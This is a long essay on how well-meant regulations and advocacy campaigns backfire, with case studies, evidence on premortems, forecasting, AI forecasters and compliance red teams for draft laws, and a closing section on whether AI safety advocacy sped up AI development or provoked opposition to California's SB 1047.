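*A measure that omits the harm* is most dangerous when the harm falls on someone outside the transaction that the rule covers. Biofuel laws counted gallons, and the airbag test used dummies the size of an average man. Benefits that never arrive are especially easy to leave out. Accident statistics, for example, don't include the GM vegetables that small developers never applied to sell. Korzekwa (2023) observes in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that regulators are blamed when they approve something that goes badly, but not when they fail to approve something good.

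*Lock-in* comes later, and is likely when a few firms gain a lot from the rule, many people each lose a little, and firms have made investments that pay off only while the rule lasts. A flaw is therefore usually easiest to fix in the first years, when there is least evidence of it.

### How certain the causes are

The airbag deaths have the most certain cause, and the link between the ozone treaty and HFCs is nearly as strong.

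The direction of the effect in Germany is well established, but its size is not. Biofuels cause harm through a longer series of steps, and researchers disagree about every step after the first. Despite this disagreement, the modelled effect is large enough to conclude that palm biodiesel did harm, but not that American corn did.

There is good evidence that FOSTA-SESTA led websites to close, but poor evidence on whether violence followed. The consent rules had a sharp, well-measured effect on trackers in 2018, but there is little evidence about later years. The claim that European GM rules concentrated the seed industry is the weakest, because much of the concentration happened before the rules.

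Because of these differences, the airbag case can support a confident claim about how a crash test fails, while the GM case can only suggest that expensive approval might keep small firms out of another industry.

### Why people discounted the warnings

Of these harms, the one from HFCs came closest to being unforeseeable, because the main substitute was not yet on the market when the rule was written. Analysts could have roughly estimated the German pollution deaths from published figures, but the deaths hardly came up in public debate.

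Other warnings came in time but were ignored, including those about FOSTA-SESTA, airbags and the European biofuel target. Legislators rarely explain why they ignored a warning, so their reasons have to be inferred partly from the circumstances.

Some warnings came from people with something to gain. Carmakers who warned that airbags could endanger children also wanted to avoid fitting them, and seed companies that complained about approval costs would have saved money under lighter rules. It was reasonable to be suspicious of both. But a company that has to build a product often knows the most about how it can fail, so campaigners who ignore interested parties lose some of the best information.

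Many warnings also came without an estimate of how large the harm would be. The economists who modelled consent rules in 2011 predicted which firms would gain but not by how much, and sex workers could not say how many of them would end up on the street. Senators weighing the bill that sex workers warned about had a murdered girl's family on one side and an unquantified danger on the other. Hirschman's objection to lists of conceivable harms applies here, but it is also a mistake to ignore a harm because there is no figure for it, as early biofuel studies did.

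Sometimes the coalition could no longer change its demand. An amendment to FOSTA-SESTA would have sent the bill back to the House. Environmentalists who turned against corn ethanol in 2007 would have lost the farmers' support, and the German Greens had opposed nuclear power since their founding. A warning is most likely to work before a coalition agrees on its demand, but critics often have no text to examine until afterwards. The German forecasts appeared in 2012, a year after the government decided to phase out nuclear power.

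### Warnings that proved wrong

Legislators also discount warnings because so many have been false. The best-known test of such warnings concerns the cost of complying with regulations. Harrington and colleagues examined environmental and workplace rules, most of them American, whose costs a regulator had forecast and someone had later studied in detail. They counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure fell within the forecast's stated error range or within 25 percent of the forecast.

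The journal version of *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) found that regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 of 28 rules and underestimated only 3. The 1999 version, which covers 25 rules, breaks down the errors.

| What the regulator forecast | Too high | About right | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
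| Cost per unit of reduction | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Some rules cost less than expected because they achieved less. Spending on OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens fell far below the forecast, mainly because firms did not fully comply. Forecasts of the cost per unit for OSHA and Environmental Protection Agency rules were too low about as often as they were too high.

Forecasts of unit costs were too high much more consistently for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, than for other rules. Industry estimates for cutting sulphur dioxide from power stations ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but permits were selling for about $150 by the time of the 1999 study. The equipment that removes the gas from smoke worked better than expected, and power stations found they could burn much more low-sulphur coal in old boilers. Delay may also have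 helped, because companies had years to look for cheaper methods while they argued that the rule was unaffordable.

In a later set of 34 comparisons, *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2017) found only a slight tendency to overestimate costs and a similar tendency for benefits. All of these studies cover rules that someone chose to re-examine, and those rules may not be typical.

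They also test regulators' forecasts of compliance costs, not critics' warnings of backfire. There seems to be no comparable count for such warnings, so 14 out of 28 is not a base rate for them. The figure does show that even officials with no obvious reason to exaggerate often overestimate the cost of a new rule.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation and confirmed only four, including the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976 and limits on the sweetener saccharin. About a third of the 88 involved real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled. The 88 were alleged false alarms rather than a sample of all alarms, so they don't show that 95 percent of safety alarms are right.

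### Two predictions of ruin

In 1974, after workers who handled vinyl chloride had died of a rare liver cancer, OSHA cut the exposure limit for the gas from a long-standing 500 parts per million to 1. Manufacturers of the gas and of PVC, the plastic made from it, sued, arguing that the new limit was technologically and economically infeasible. They cited a consultant's report that it would raise the price of vinyl chloride from 7.41 to 12.71 cents a pound. Justice Clark, writing for a federal appeals court, rejected the challenge in *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975).

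The main producers complied within 18 months, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. OSHA's own consultant had estimated the total cost at about $1 billion, but the industry spent $228 million to $278 million, partly because, within a year, a company began selling a new process for stripping leftover gas out of the plastic. OSHA had not known that this would happen. The official who set the limit called everyone's projections "essentially conjectural", including those of the unions that supported him.

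The carmakers' predictions are harder to judge. In September 1970 General Motors wrote to Senator Edmund Muskie about a bill to cut emissions from 1975 cars by 90 percent. The company said that, as far as it knew, this "simply is not technologically possible" (letter printed in the Congressional Record, 1970). According to testimony quoted by the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign website, a vice president later told Congress that putting catalytic converters on all 1975 models could conceivably bring a "complete stoppage" of production.

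Almost all carmakers fitted catalysts for 1975, and emissions rules had only a minor effect on total sales (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004, *Effect of Emissions Regulation on Vehicle Attributes, Cost, and Price*). The prediction of a stoppage was wrong. The claim in the letter was never tested, because the government replaced the original 1975 limits with weaker ones and delayed the full cuts in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide until 1980 and 1981. Chen and colleagues also found that regulators' cost forecasts for cars tended to be too low, so officials do not always overestimate costs.

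### What a new warning is worth

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of every 1,000 proposed laws would backfire, and that a critic warns against 80 of those 100. A warning from this critic should worry a campaigner more if the critic rarely objects to the other 900 laws.

| Share of harmless laws the critic warns against | False warnings | Correct warnings | Chance that a law backfires, given a warning |
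|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 80 | 80 ÷ 125 = 64% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 80 ÷ 260 = 31% |
| 80% | 720 | 80 | 80 ÷ 800 = 10% |

The critic in the last row spots as many bad laws as the others, but the chance of a backfire stays at 10 percent whether that critic warns or stays silent. If the critic in the middle row stays silent, the chance falls to under 3 percent, since only 20 of the 740 laws the critic doesn't warn about are bad.

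Even the most selective critic in the table is wrong about a third of the time. A 64 percent chance of backfire is still a strong reason to redraft a law, and a 31 percent chance may be enough if the harm would be severe and hard to reverse. A campaign that acts only on warnings it is sure are true will ignore most of the useful ones.

Nobody knows these rates for real critics, and one source can have different rates for different kinds of claim. In the 1970s General Motors warned that airbags could hurt children and that catalytic converters might stop production, and only the airbag warning was right. The warning about converters depended on what the company's engineers could achieve, which outsiders could hardly check and the company had reason to understate. The airbag warning concerned a physical danger that other researchers had already tested, and a regulator could have checked it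 with a child-sized dummy.

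## Forecasting and red-teaming methods, and the evidence for them

A campaign can look for problems in its own demand while drafting it, without waiting for critics to point them out. The methods for doing so come mostly from business, the armed forces and research on forecasting, so most of the evidence about them concerns projects and experiments, not laws.

### Premortems

A *premortem* is an exercise in which a team assumes that its plan has failed and writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized it with a short magazine article, *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007). In Klein's description, the leader explains the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each until the list is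 complete, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

In one of Klein's examples, a man who had said nothing in a long planning meeting pointed out that new software for planning air campaigns would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

Klein's article also cites a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Collins, in *The premortem*, people in the experiment who treated an event as certain gave about 30 percent more reasons for it, but nobody assessed how good the reasons were. Klein's article makes the stronger, much-quoted claim that the experiment found that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it.

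Later experiments tested the premortem itself. In a 2010 study by Beth Veinott, Klein and a colleague, 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for swine flu. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) reported a similar drop among 53 students who assessed a plan for a computer security breach. A second experiment found no difference in confidence between people who did the exercise alone and those who did it in a group. But losing confidence is useful only if the plan is bad, and these experiments did not check whether the plans were bad.

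The best evidence comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes. They gave 101 experienced managers and engineers, in small teams, 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. The scenario came from a real project, so the judges knew which problems had surprised the original planners. Teams that did a premortem found more of those problems than teams that brainstormed, and more risks that the judges rated as both creative and plausible. However, the exercise had no opponent looking for ways around the plan, as a company facing a new law would.

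### From a list of dangers to a probability

A premortem produces the kind of list that Hirschman objected to, with no probabilities attached. Forecasters try to supply them.

One way is to use a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases. The forecaster counts how often the outcome occurred in those cases, then adjusts that rate for whatever is unusual about the new case. Starting from a simple rate like this is often better than trusting an expert. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that the scientists did no better than simple models and often did worse, partly because they overestimated how well behavioural interventions work. The 28 rules that Harrington and colleagues checked are a reference class for compliance costs, but campaigners have none for backfires.

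A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an outcome if a policy is adopted and its probability if the policy is not. The difference between the two may not be the effect of the policy, as Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Forecasters might think a bad economy in 2027 more likely if the Democrats win the 2026 elections, because a bad economy in 2026 would help the Democrats win and might then continue. Similarly, they might expect more trafficking if a country passes a law against it, because rising trafficking can prompt such a law.

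Forecasters can reduce this problem by assuming the same background conditions in both cases, such as the same level of trafficking. Comparing two drafts of one bill also helps, because similar circumstances would lead to either draft. This is usually the comparison a campaign needs.

In a forecasting tournament, organisers put the same questions to many people and score the answers once the outcomes are known. People with the best records are called superforecasters. In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about long-term dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025.

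The largest body of evidence on predicting the effects of interventions comes from a website where researchers post studies so that people can forecast the results before they are known. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. People overestimated effects, but the average forecast was still a good guide to the result. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field did not help. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate.

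Experts can also be slow to accept bad news. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* describes an intervention that did not work. Forecasters had been too optimistic about it. Telling them about a pilot barely changed their minds, and self-described experts in the area were especially resistant. Campaigners are self-declared experts on their own proposal, so they should ask outsiders for forecasts too, and average the answers.

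### A question someone could have asked in 2009

A forecasting question needs a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. A privacy group could have asked this one in 2009, before the EU amended the ePrivacy Directive:

> If the EU makes consent a condition for placing most cookies by 31 December 2009, will more than half of the popular European websites that ask for consent in June 2018 require more clicks to refuse than to accept?

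To settle the question, a researcher would visit a few hundred popular sites in June 2018 and count clicks. If the EU had not changed the law, the group would have cancelled the question. The wording covers whatever law is in force by 2018 because new legislation could pass during the nine years, as the GDPR did. A real campaign would also want a version that resolved within two or three years.

Suppose two people answer. A lawyer who worked on the amendment says 30 percent, because she expects regulators to insist on a fair choice. A web designer says 80 percent, because the sites will write the consent question themselves and lose money whenever someone refuses. In fact, most sites that asked for consent in 2018 hid the option to refuse behind a second button, so the answer is yes.

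The usual way to score such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p*<sub>i</sub> − *o*<sub>i</sub>)²

Here *N* is the number of questions, *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability given for question *i*, and *o*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. With a single question, the lawyer's score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and the designer's is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.

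| Forecaster | Probability | Score, given that the answer was yes | Score if the answer had been no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Designer | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains. If the designer believes 80 percent and says so, the expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Claiming certainty would worsen it to 0.20, and saying 50 percent would worsen it to 0.25.

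One question can't show that the designer is the better forecaster, because a single good forecast may be luck. An average over many questions can also mislead. If the answer to 90 percent of the questions is "yes", someone who always forecasts 90 percent scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which scores AI systems on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, therefore compares each result with the score from always forecasting the base rate.

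The campaign could have used the forecasts before 2018. When two sensible people disagree widely, that is a reason to find out what each of them knows. The designer's reasoning also suggests a remedy, a clause that makes refusing as easy as accepting. The group could then have asked the same question about a draft with that clause. It would also have needed a question about colours and layout, which can steer visitors even when there is a reject button.

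### Forecasts by AI systems

Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander. AI systems produce forecasts in minutes, and in 2026 the best ones became about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions.

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the superforecasters were still ahead in October 2025. By July 2026 several systems were statistically level with them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolating their results.

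A separate contest on the forecasting site Metaculus had a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. A team of all 274 AI systems did far worse than the top ten, so it is better to consult a few good systems than to average many. Contests like these are more convincing than tests on past events, where information about the outcome can leak to the model. *AI Forecasting in 2026* finds this problem in several earlier claims of superhuman forecasting.

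Some of the success on ForecastBench may depend on market prices, which a campaign would not have for a question about clause 7 of a draft bill. Forecasters receive the current market price for questions taken from prediction markets. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that by August 2026 none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) reports a test that is more relevant to policy. Vivalt gave AI models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised experiments, and asked the models to predict the results. She measured errors in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people normally vary. (For the height of adult men, one standard deviation is about 7 centimetres.) On 862 results from papers released since May 2026,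 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a typical error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average result of the other papers, a crude reference class.

The models were also fairly well calibrated. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80 percent of the time, and the ranges from five of the six models contained it between 75 and 83 percent of the time. The forecasts tended to be better when the study plan was longer, which suggests that a campaign should give a model the full text of the bill rather than a summary.

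An experiment has a fixed treatment, though, whereas a company can choose how to respond to a law. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) adds that models which get the main effects right may still exaggerate their size, and that most of the evidence comes from online experiments that use a piece of text as the treatment.

AI systems have also been weaker at conditional forecasts, the kind campaigns most need. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested models about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The specialists Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought that AI was improving at these but still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and compare the results, which they can't do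 with a real law.

AI progress is hard to forecast. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. A campaign whose law depends on what AI will be able to do in three years should be suspicious of even confident forecasts.

### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

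Teams often appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan, whether or not that person believes the argument. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether this works as well as real disagreement.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which participants decided how much compensation an injured person should get. Each participant favoured a low sum and learned that two others agreed. In some groups, a fourth person argued for a high sum. Some participants believed that this was the person's real opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. Both sets of participants read the same arguments, which the experimenters had written in advance. Afterwards, everyone listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for the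 view they already held.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one who held the assigned view, one who held the opposite view, and one whose opinion was unknown. People produced more and better solutions with the real dissenter than with any of the three. Even someone who does disagree therefore seems to lose influence once the group regards the disagreement as a role. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that it is hard to have a proper argument with someone who is pretending.

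Staged dissent still has some use. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two plans built on opposite assumptions. Across 25 groups, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. A campaign that can't find a real critic could use either method, but Nemeth's results favour finding someone who really thinks the law is a mistake. Freedom Network USA, which served trafficking victims and opposed FOSTA-SESTA, would have been a good choice in 2017.

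### War games and compliance red teams

In a policy war game, players take the roles of companies, regulators, users and foreign governments. The organisers give each player a goal, some resources and private information. Over several rounds, the players make moves and respond to one another, and an umpire decides the consequences. The game gives planners a record of moves they had not expected.

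Evidence that such games predict real events is scarce. The closest recent work, *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tests whether AI can stand in for the players. Zhu and colleagues repeated three foreign-policy experiments with simulated participants, who responded in the same direction as the original human participants, though the size of the effects was less reliable. They recommend using simulations to choose what to test on people, which would also be an inexpensive way to choose scenarios for a war game. However, matching how people respond in an experiment doesn't show that simulations can predict what governments do.

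A *red team* is a group that looks for ways a plan or rule could fail, be evaded or be exploited. For a draft law, the most useful red team plays a single company that wants to obey the law as cheaply as possible. It marks everything in the text that the company may decide for itself. It then lists the company's lawful responses, such as complying fully, meeting only the letter of the law, moving abroad or closing the service, and estimates the cost of each. The drafters revise the text and the red team tries again, until the company's cheapest option is one the campaign can accept.

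The calculation for the cookie rules fits in a small table. Suppose a website earns 100 from advertising when every visitor accepts cookies and 50 when every visitor refuses, since ads without cookie identifiers sell for about half the price. The acceptance rates in the table are roughly those of illow's banner with the "X" and of the most successful banners noyb describes.

| The website's response | Share who accept | Advertising income |
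|---|---|---|
| Stop using tracking cookies | None | 50 |
| Use a banner that is easy to refuse | 30% | 30 + 35 = 65 |
| Use a banner that is hard to refuse | 90% | 90 + 5 = 95 |

The unfair banner earns 30 more than the fair one, so a website will prefer the unfair banner unless it expects fines and bad publicity to cost more than 30. Nobody had these figures in 2009, but a red team could have ranked the three options without them.

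There seem to be no controlled tests of compliance red teams on draft laws. The case for them is that companies do look for ways around rules. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) lists designing around the rules and moving to less regulated places among the known risks of overregulation. The paper's tool for comparing AI policies scores how strongly each proposal emphasises goals such as safety or competition. It deliberately doesn't judge whether the proposal would work, so a bill could score highly on safety and still contain an obvious loophole.

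### Incentive models, pilots and expiry dates

The table above is a simple model of incentives. Economists build more elaborate ones, such as Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker's model of consent rules, but even a very crude model can be useful. Suppose a website earns $200,000 a year from personal ads, and a new law creates a 1 percent annual chance of a prosecution that would cost $50 million. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, more than the ads earn, so the site closes the section even if nearly every ad is innocent. The figures are invented, but anyone could have done this calculation for FOSTA-SESTA before the vote.

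In a pilot, a regulator applies a rule to some firms or regions first and compares them with the rest, so it can measure the rule's effects instead of assuming them. This would have suited cookie banners, because a regulator could have tried several designs on real visitors before approving any. It would have been nearly useless for ethanol, because the forest clearing depended on the world price of corn, which a pilot in one American state would hardly have changed. Companies may also behave unusually well during a pilot if they know it will determine the final rule.

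Some effects of a law appear only after it has been in force for years. Carvão and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma, the idea from a 1980 book that a new technology is easy to control before anyone knows its effects and hard to control afterwards. An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a law, because it lapses unless they renew it. A review clause requires someone to examine the law's effects by a certain date.

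An expiry date gives opponents a second chance to defeat a good law, when the public may have stopped paying attention. A review may change nothing for years. The EU's biofuel directive required a report on indirect land-use change, but the EU did not limit food-crop fuels until five years after that report was due. The ozone treaty's reviews worked better because its members could act on them at their next annual meeting. A campaign should therefore ask for a review with a deadline, a duty on companies to supply data, and a body with the power to change the rule. An expiry date makes most sense for a single provision that the campaign has doubts about.

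### Which methods might have found the harms

The following matches are judgements made with hindsight, and nobody has tested them.

| Harm | Method most likely to find it beforehand | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie banners that steer visitors | Compliance red team | High |
| Websites closing sections after FOSTA-SESTA | Incentive model, and interviews with sex workers | High for the closures, low for how many people they would hurt |
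| Deaths from German coal plants | Estimate of the coal power needed, multiplied by known death rates | High, within a wide range |
| Land clearing caused by biofuels | Premortem that includes a grain economist, then conditional forecasts | High for the mechanism, low for its size |
| GM approval costs that shut out small developers | Red team that plays a university with one new crop | Moderate |
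| Growth of HFCs after the ozone treaty | None before 1987, scheduled reviews afterwards | Low |
| Children killed by airbags | Pilot, or crash tests with child-sized dummies | Very high |

These ratings are probably too generous. According to PSNet's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (2005), three experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who learned how an event had turned out came to see the outcome as fairly inevitable. The table also leaves out false alarms. There had been warning signs about the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after one failed in the cold. But *Hindsight bias* argues that to prevent the disaster without hindsight, NASA would have had to deal with every warning that looked equally serious, which would have cost far more than fixing the seals.

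A premortem on the ozone treaty in 1987 would also have produced a long list of possible problems, perhaps with food spoiling in broken refrigerators near the top. Forecasts help shorten a list like this, but they rank some real dangers too low.

People outside the airbag and FOSTA-SESTA campaigns already knew about the dangers, so talking to real critics might have helped more than any exercise among the campaigners.

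### A two-week review

A campaign with a few staff could combine these methods as follows. Nobody has tested the combination, and the timetable is only a suggestion.

1. **Days 1 and 2: write down the goal.** One person sets out the exact text the campaign wants, the result it is meant to achieve and what would probably happen without it. The team also records what evidence would persuade it to change the demand.
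2. **Day 3: hold a premortem.** The team imagines that the law passed five years ago and that the problem is now worse. People write their reasons alone before anyone speaks, and the most senior person speaks last. (Klein has the project manager go first, which may discourage junior staff from disagreeing.)
3. **Days 4 to 6: bring in opponents.** Two or three people play a company looking for its cheapest lawful response, and at least one of them should have worked in the industry. Others interview three real critics of the proposal and several people who would have to live with its effects.
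4. **Days 7 and 8: estimate sizes.** The team chooses the five most worrying harms and gives each a low and a high estimate. If there is no figure for a harm, it writes "unknown", not zero.
5. **Days 9 to 11: collect forecasts.** It turns each harm into a question with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. About ten people, half of them from outside the campaign, and two or three good AI systems answer separately. They do so for the current draft and for a draft with the proposed repairs, and the team takes the median of each set of answers.
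6. **Days 12 and 13: redraft.** The team makes the repairs that cost little and takes the expensive ones to its coalition partners.
7. **Day 14: decide.** The coalition keeps, changes or drops the demand. It files the forecasts with a date for scoring them and names someone to watch for early signs of each harm.

Campaigners should require stronger reasons for bigger repairs. Even a 10 percent chance of trouble justifies adding a sentence about reject buttons, but giving up the whole law needs a much stronger reason.

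### Objections

A two-week review need not delay most campaigns, because they could do it long before any vote and keep the results ready. Germany's anti-nuclear movement was over thirty years old when Merkel's government took eight reactors offline within four days of the Fukushima accident, and privacy groups had years before the GDPR passed. Sometimes a campaign has less time because a bill changes overnight, and then one afternoon with a compliance red team is better than nothing. When delay would lead to deaths, the campaign can press its demand while it runs the review.

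**It gives opponents material to use against the campaign.** Industry lobbyists would exploit a leaked memo headed "How our law could fail." The ethanol lobby embarrassed NRDC just by quoting its old praise for corn ethanol, and opponents of FOSTA-SESTA used the Justice Department's letter in a similar way. A campaign can limit the danger by keeping its list of possible failures private and publishing the fixes. It should not hide a serious harm that it has decided to accept, because legislators and the people affected need to know about it, and a cover-up would do more damage than the memo. Industry lawyers will probably find the loopholes even without the memo.

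**It gives false confidence.** The evidence supports this objection better than the other two. In the swine flu experiment, students who did a premortem first lost confidence in the plan, but after they thought of solutions, their confidence rose more than any other group's. Nobody tested whether the solutions worked. A campaign could easily become more attached to a flawed law in the same way, because it has red-teamed it. Asking outsiders to forecast the effects of the repaired draft is a partial safeguard, and so is scoring the forecasts later, although a small campaign may need years to collect enough results to learn from. A review that finds no problems is weak evidence that a law is safe, especially if the people who ran it wanted the law to pass.

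## Whether AI safety advocacy has already backfired

A campaign can do harm without getting a law passed, because its warnings may inspire people to do what it warns against and its organising may rouse opponents. Critics say both have happened to AI safety advocates, who want to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe such as human extinction. Testing this criticism requires estimating what would have happened if the advocates had said less or organised differently, which is even harder than estimating what would have happened without a particular law.

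### Did the warnings speed up AI?

Many of the warnings go back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer who at first wanted to build a superhuman AI. According to Arc, he founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to help build one. He later decided that such a machine would probably kill everyone, and his institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began to warn of the danger. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that entrepreneurs set out to build superhuman AI because these warnings convinced them it was possible and immensely powerful.

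He traces the movement's links to three leading AI companies. The investor Peter Thiel donated to Yudkowsky's institute, met DeepMind's founder at one of its events and became the company's first investor. Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to the movement, also invested early. In 2015 Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, and months later they co-founded OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of safety work, directed $30 million to OpenAI, and its leader, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic, citing ideas from the safety movement. For years the movement also invited AI companies to recruit at its conferences.

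Landau-Taylor is hostile to the AI safety movement, but friendlier writers accept his main point. Schmied's *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (2026) says that safety activity contributed "to varying extents" to the founding of all three companies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* adds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller about the dangers of AI, *Superintelligence*, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI.

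Helping to found a company does not necessarily speed up a technology, though. In 2012 researchers in Toronto, including Sutskever, showed how well large neural networks could recognise images. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. AI would have advanced without the advocates, and their influence differs from company to company. DeepMind's founders already wanted to build a general AI and might have found other investors. The Amodeis were already building large models at OpenAI. OpenAI is the best evidence for Landau-Taylor's argument, because fear of unsafe AI was one of the reasons for founding it, and its release of ChatGPT in 2022 made larger companies hurry.

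AI safety advocates' warnings probably made today's AI arrive sooner, but nobody seems to have estimated by how much. Landau-Taylor compares the advocates to the anti-nuclear movement, whose victories led to more coal burning. In Germany, economists could model which power plants ran instead of the closed reactors, but no such model exists for a world without OpenAI.

Safety research gained too, since the companies hired many safety researchers and gave them computing power. Some of that work contributed to both safety and commercial AI. Safety researchers helped develop a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Suppose the warnings brought powerful AI forward by three years but also multiplied safety research by five. That would be a good trade only if the research needed more people and money rather than more time.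 Schmied guesses there is a 60 percent chance that safety work has done more good than harm so far, but admits to having very little confidence in that figure.

Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two of the movement's leaders, one of them then the head of MIRI, whether their campaign might inspire people to build what they feared. By his account, both found this plausible and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh it. He published the story twelve years later, so it can't be checked the way a warning published in 2013 could be. But Transformer reports that advocates avoided publicity for years for fear of setting off a race, so the danger was well known. Landau-Taylor concedes that he had imagined a race between countries, while the one that came was between American companies.

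He also forecasts that if advocates convince the American government that AI is too powerful to leave to companies, the government will fund and direct the research for military purposes instead of slowing it down. He gives no date or probability. The government's response has been milder so far. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report on AI risks and began work on incident reporting.

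Landau-Taylor thinks that slowing AI down would be pointless because American institutions are getting worse at handling hard problems. Someone replying to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that dangerous AI would probably cause smaller disasters first, and slower progress would leave more time to learn from them. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Landau-Taylor objected that there was never one movement with one plan. This matters because whether advocacy backfired depends on what the advocates wanted. Someone who founded a company to build AI more safely than its rivals may think the warnings worked, while someone who wanted nobody to build it has much more reason to regret them.

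### How California's SB 1047 roused the industry

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required companies to run safety tests on any AI model that cost more than $100 million to train, and to limit the risks they found. Fortune (2024) reported an intense lobbying campaign against it. According to Pluribus News, more than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill, more than three times as many as supported it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, told Fortune (2024) that he had not expected such strong opposition, because the group tried to pick "super-reasonable issues".

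California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A safety advocate could share some of the reasons he gave in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). He argued that regulating only the largest models might give people "a false sense of security", because smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that makes large developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks. Project Liberty's *From veto to victory* credits a year of work to bring legislators, companies and safety advocates together. At the time of the veto, one of SB 1047's sponsors said the bill had "inspired a national movement" (California State Senate). New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier developers too, which gives that claim some support, although sponsors often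 say such things after a defeat.

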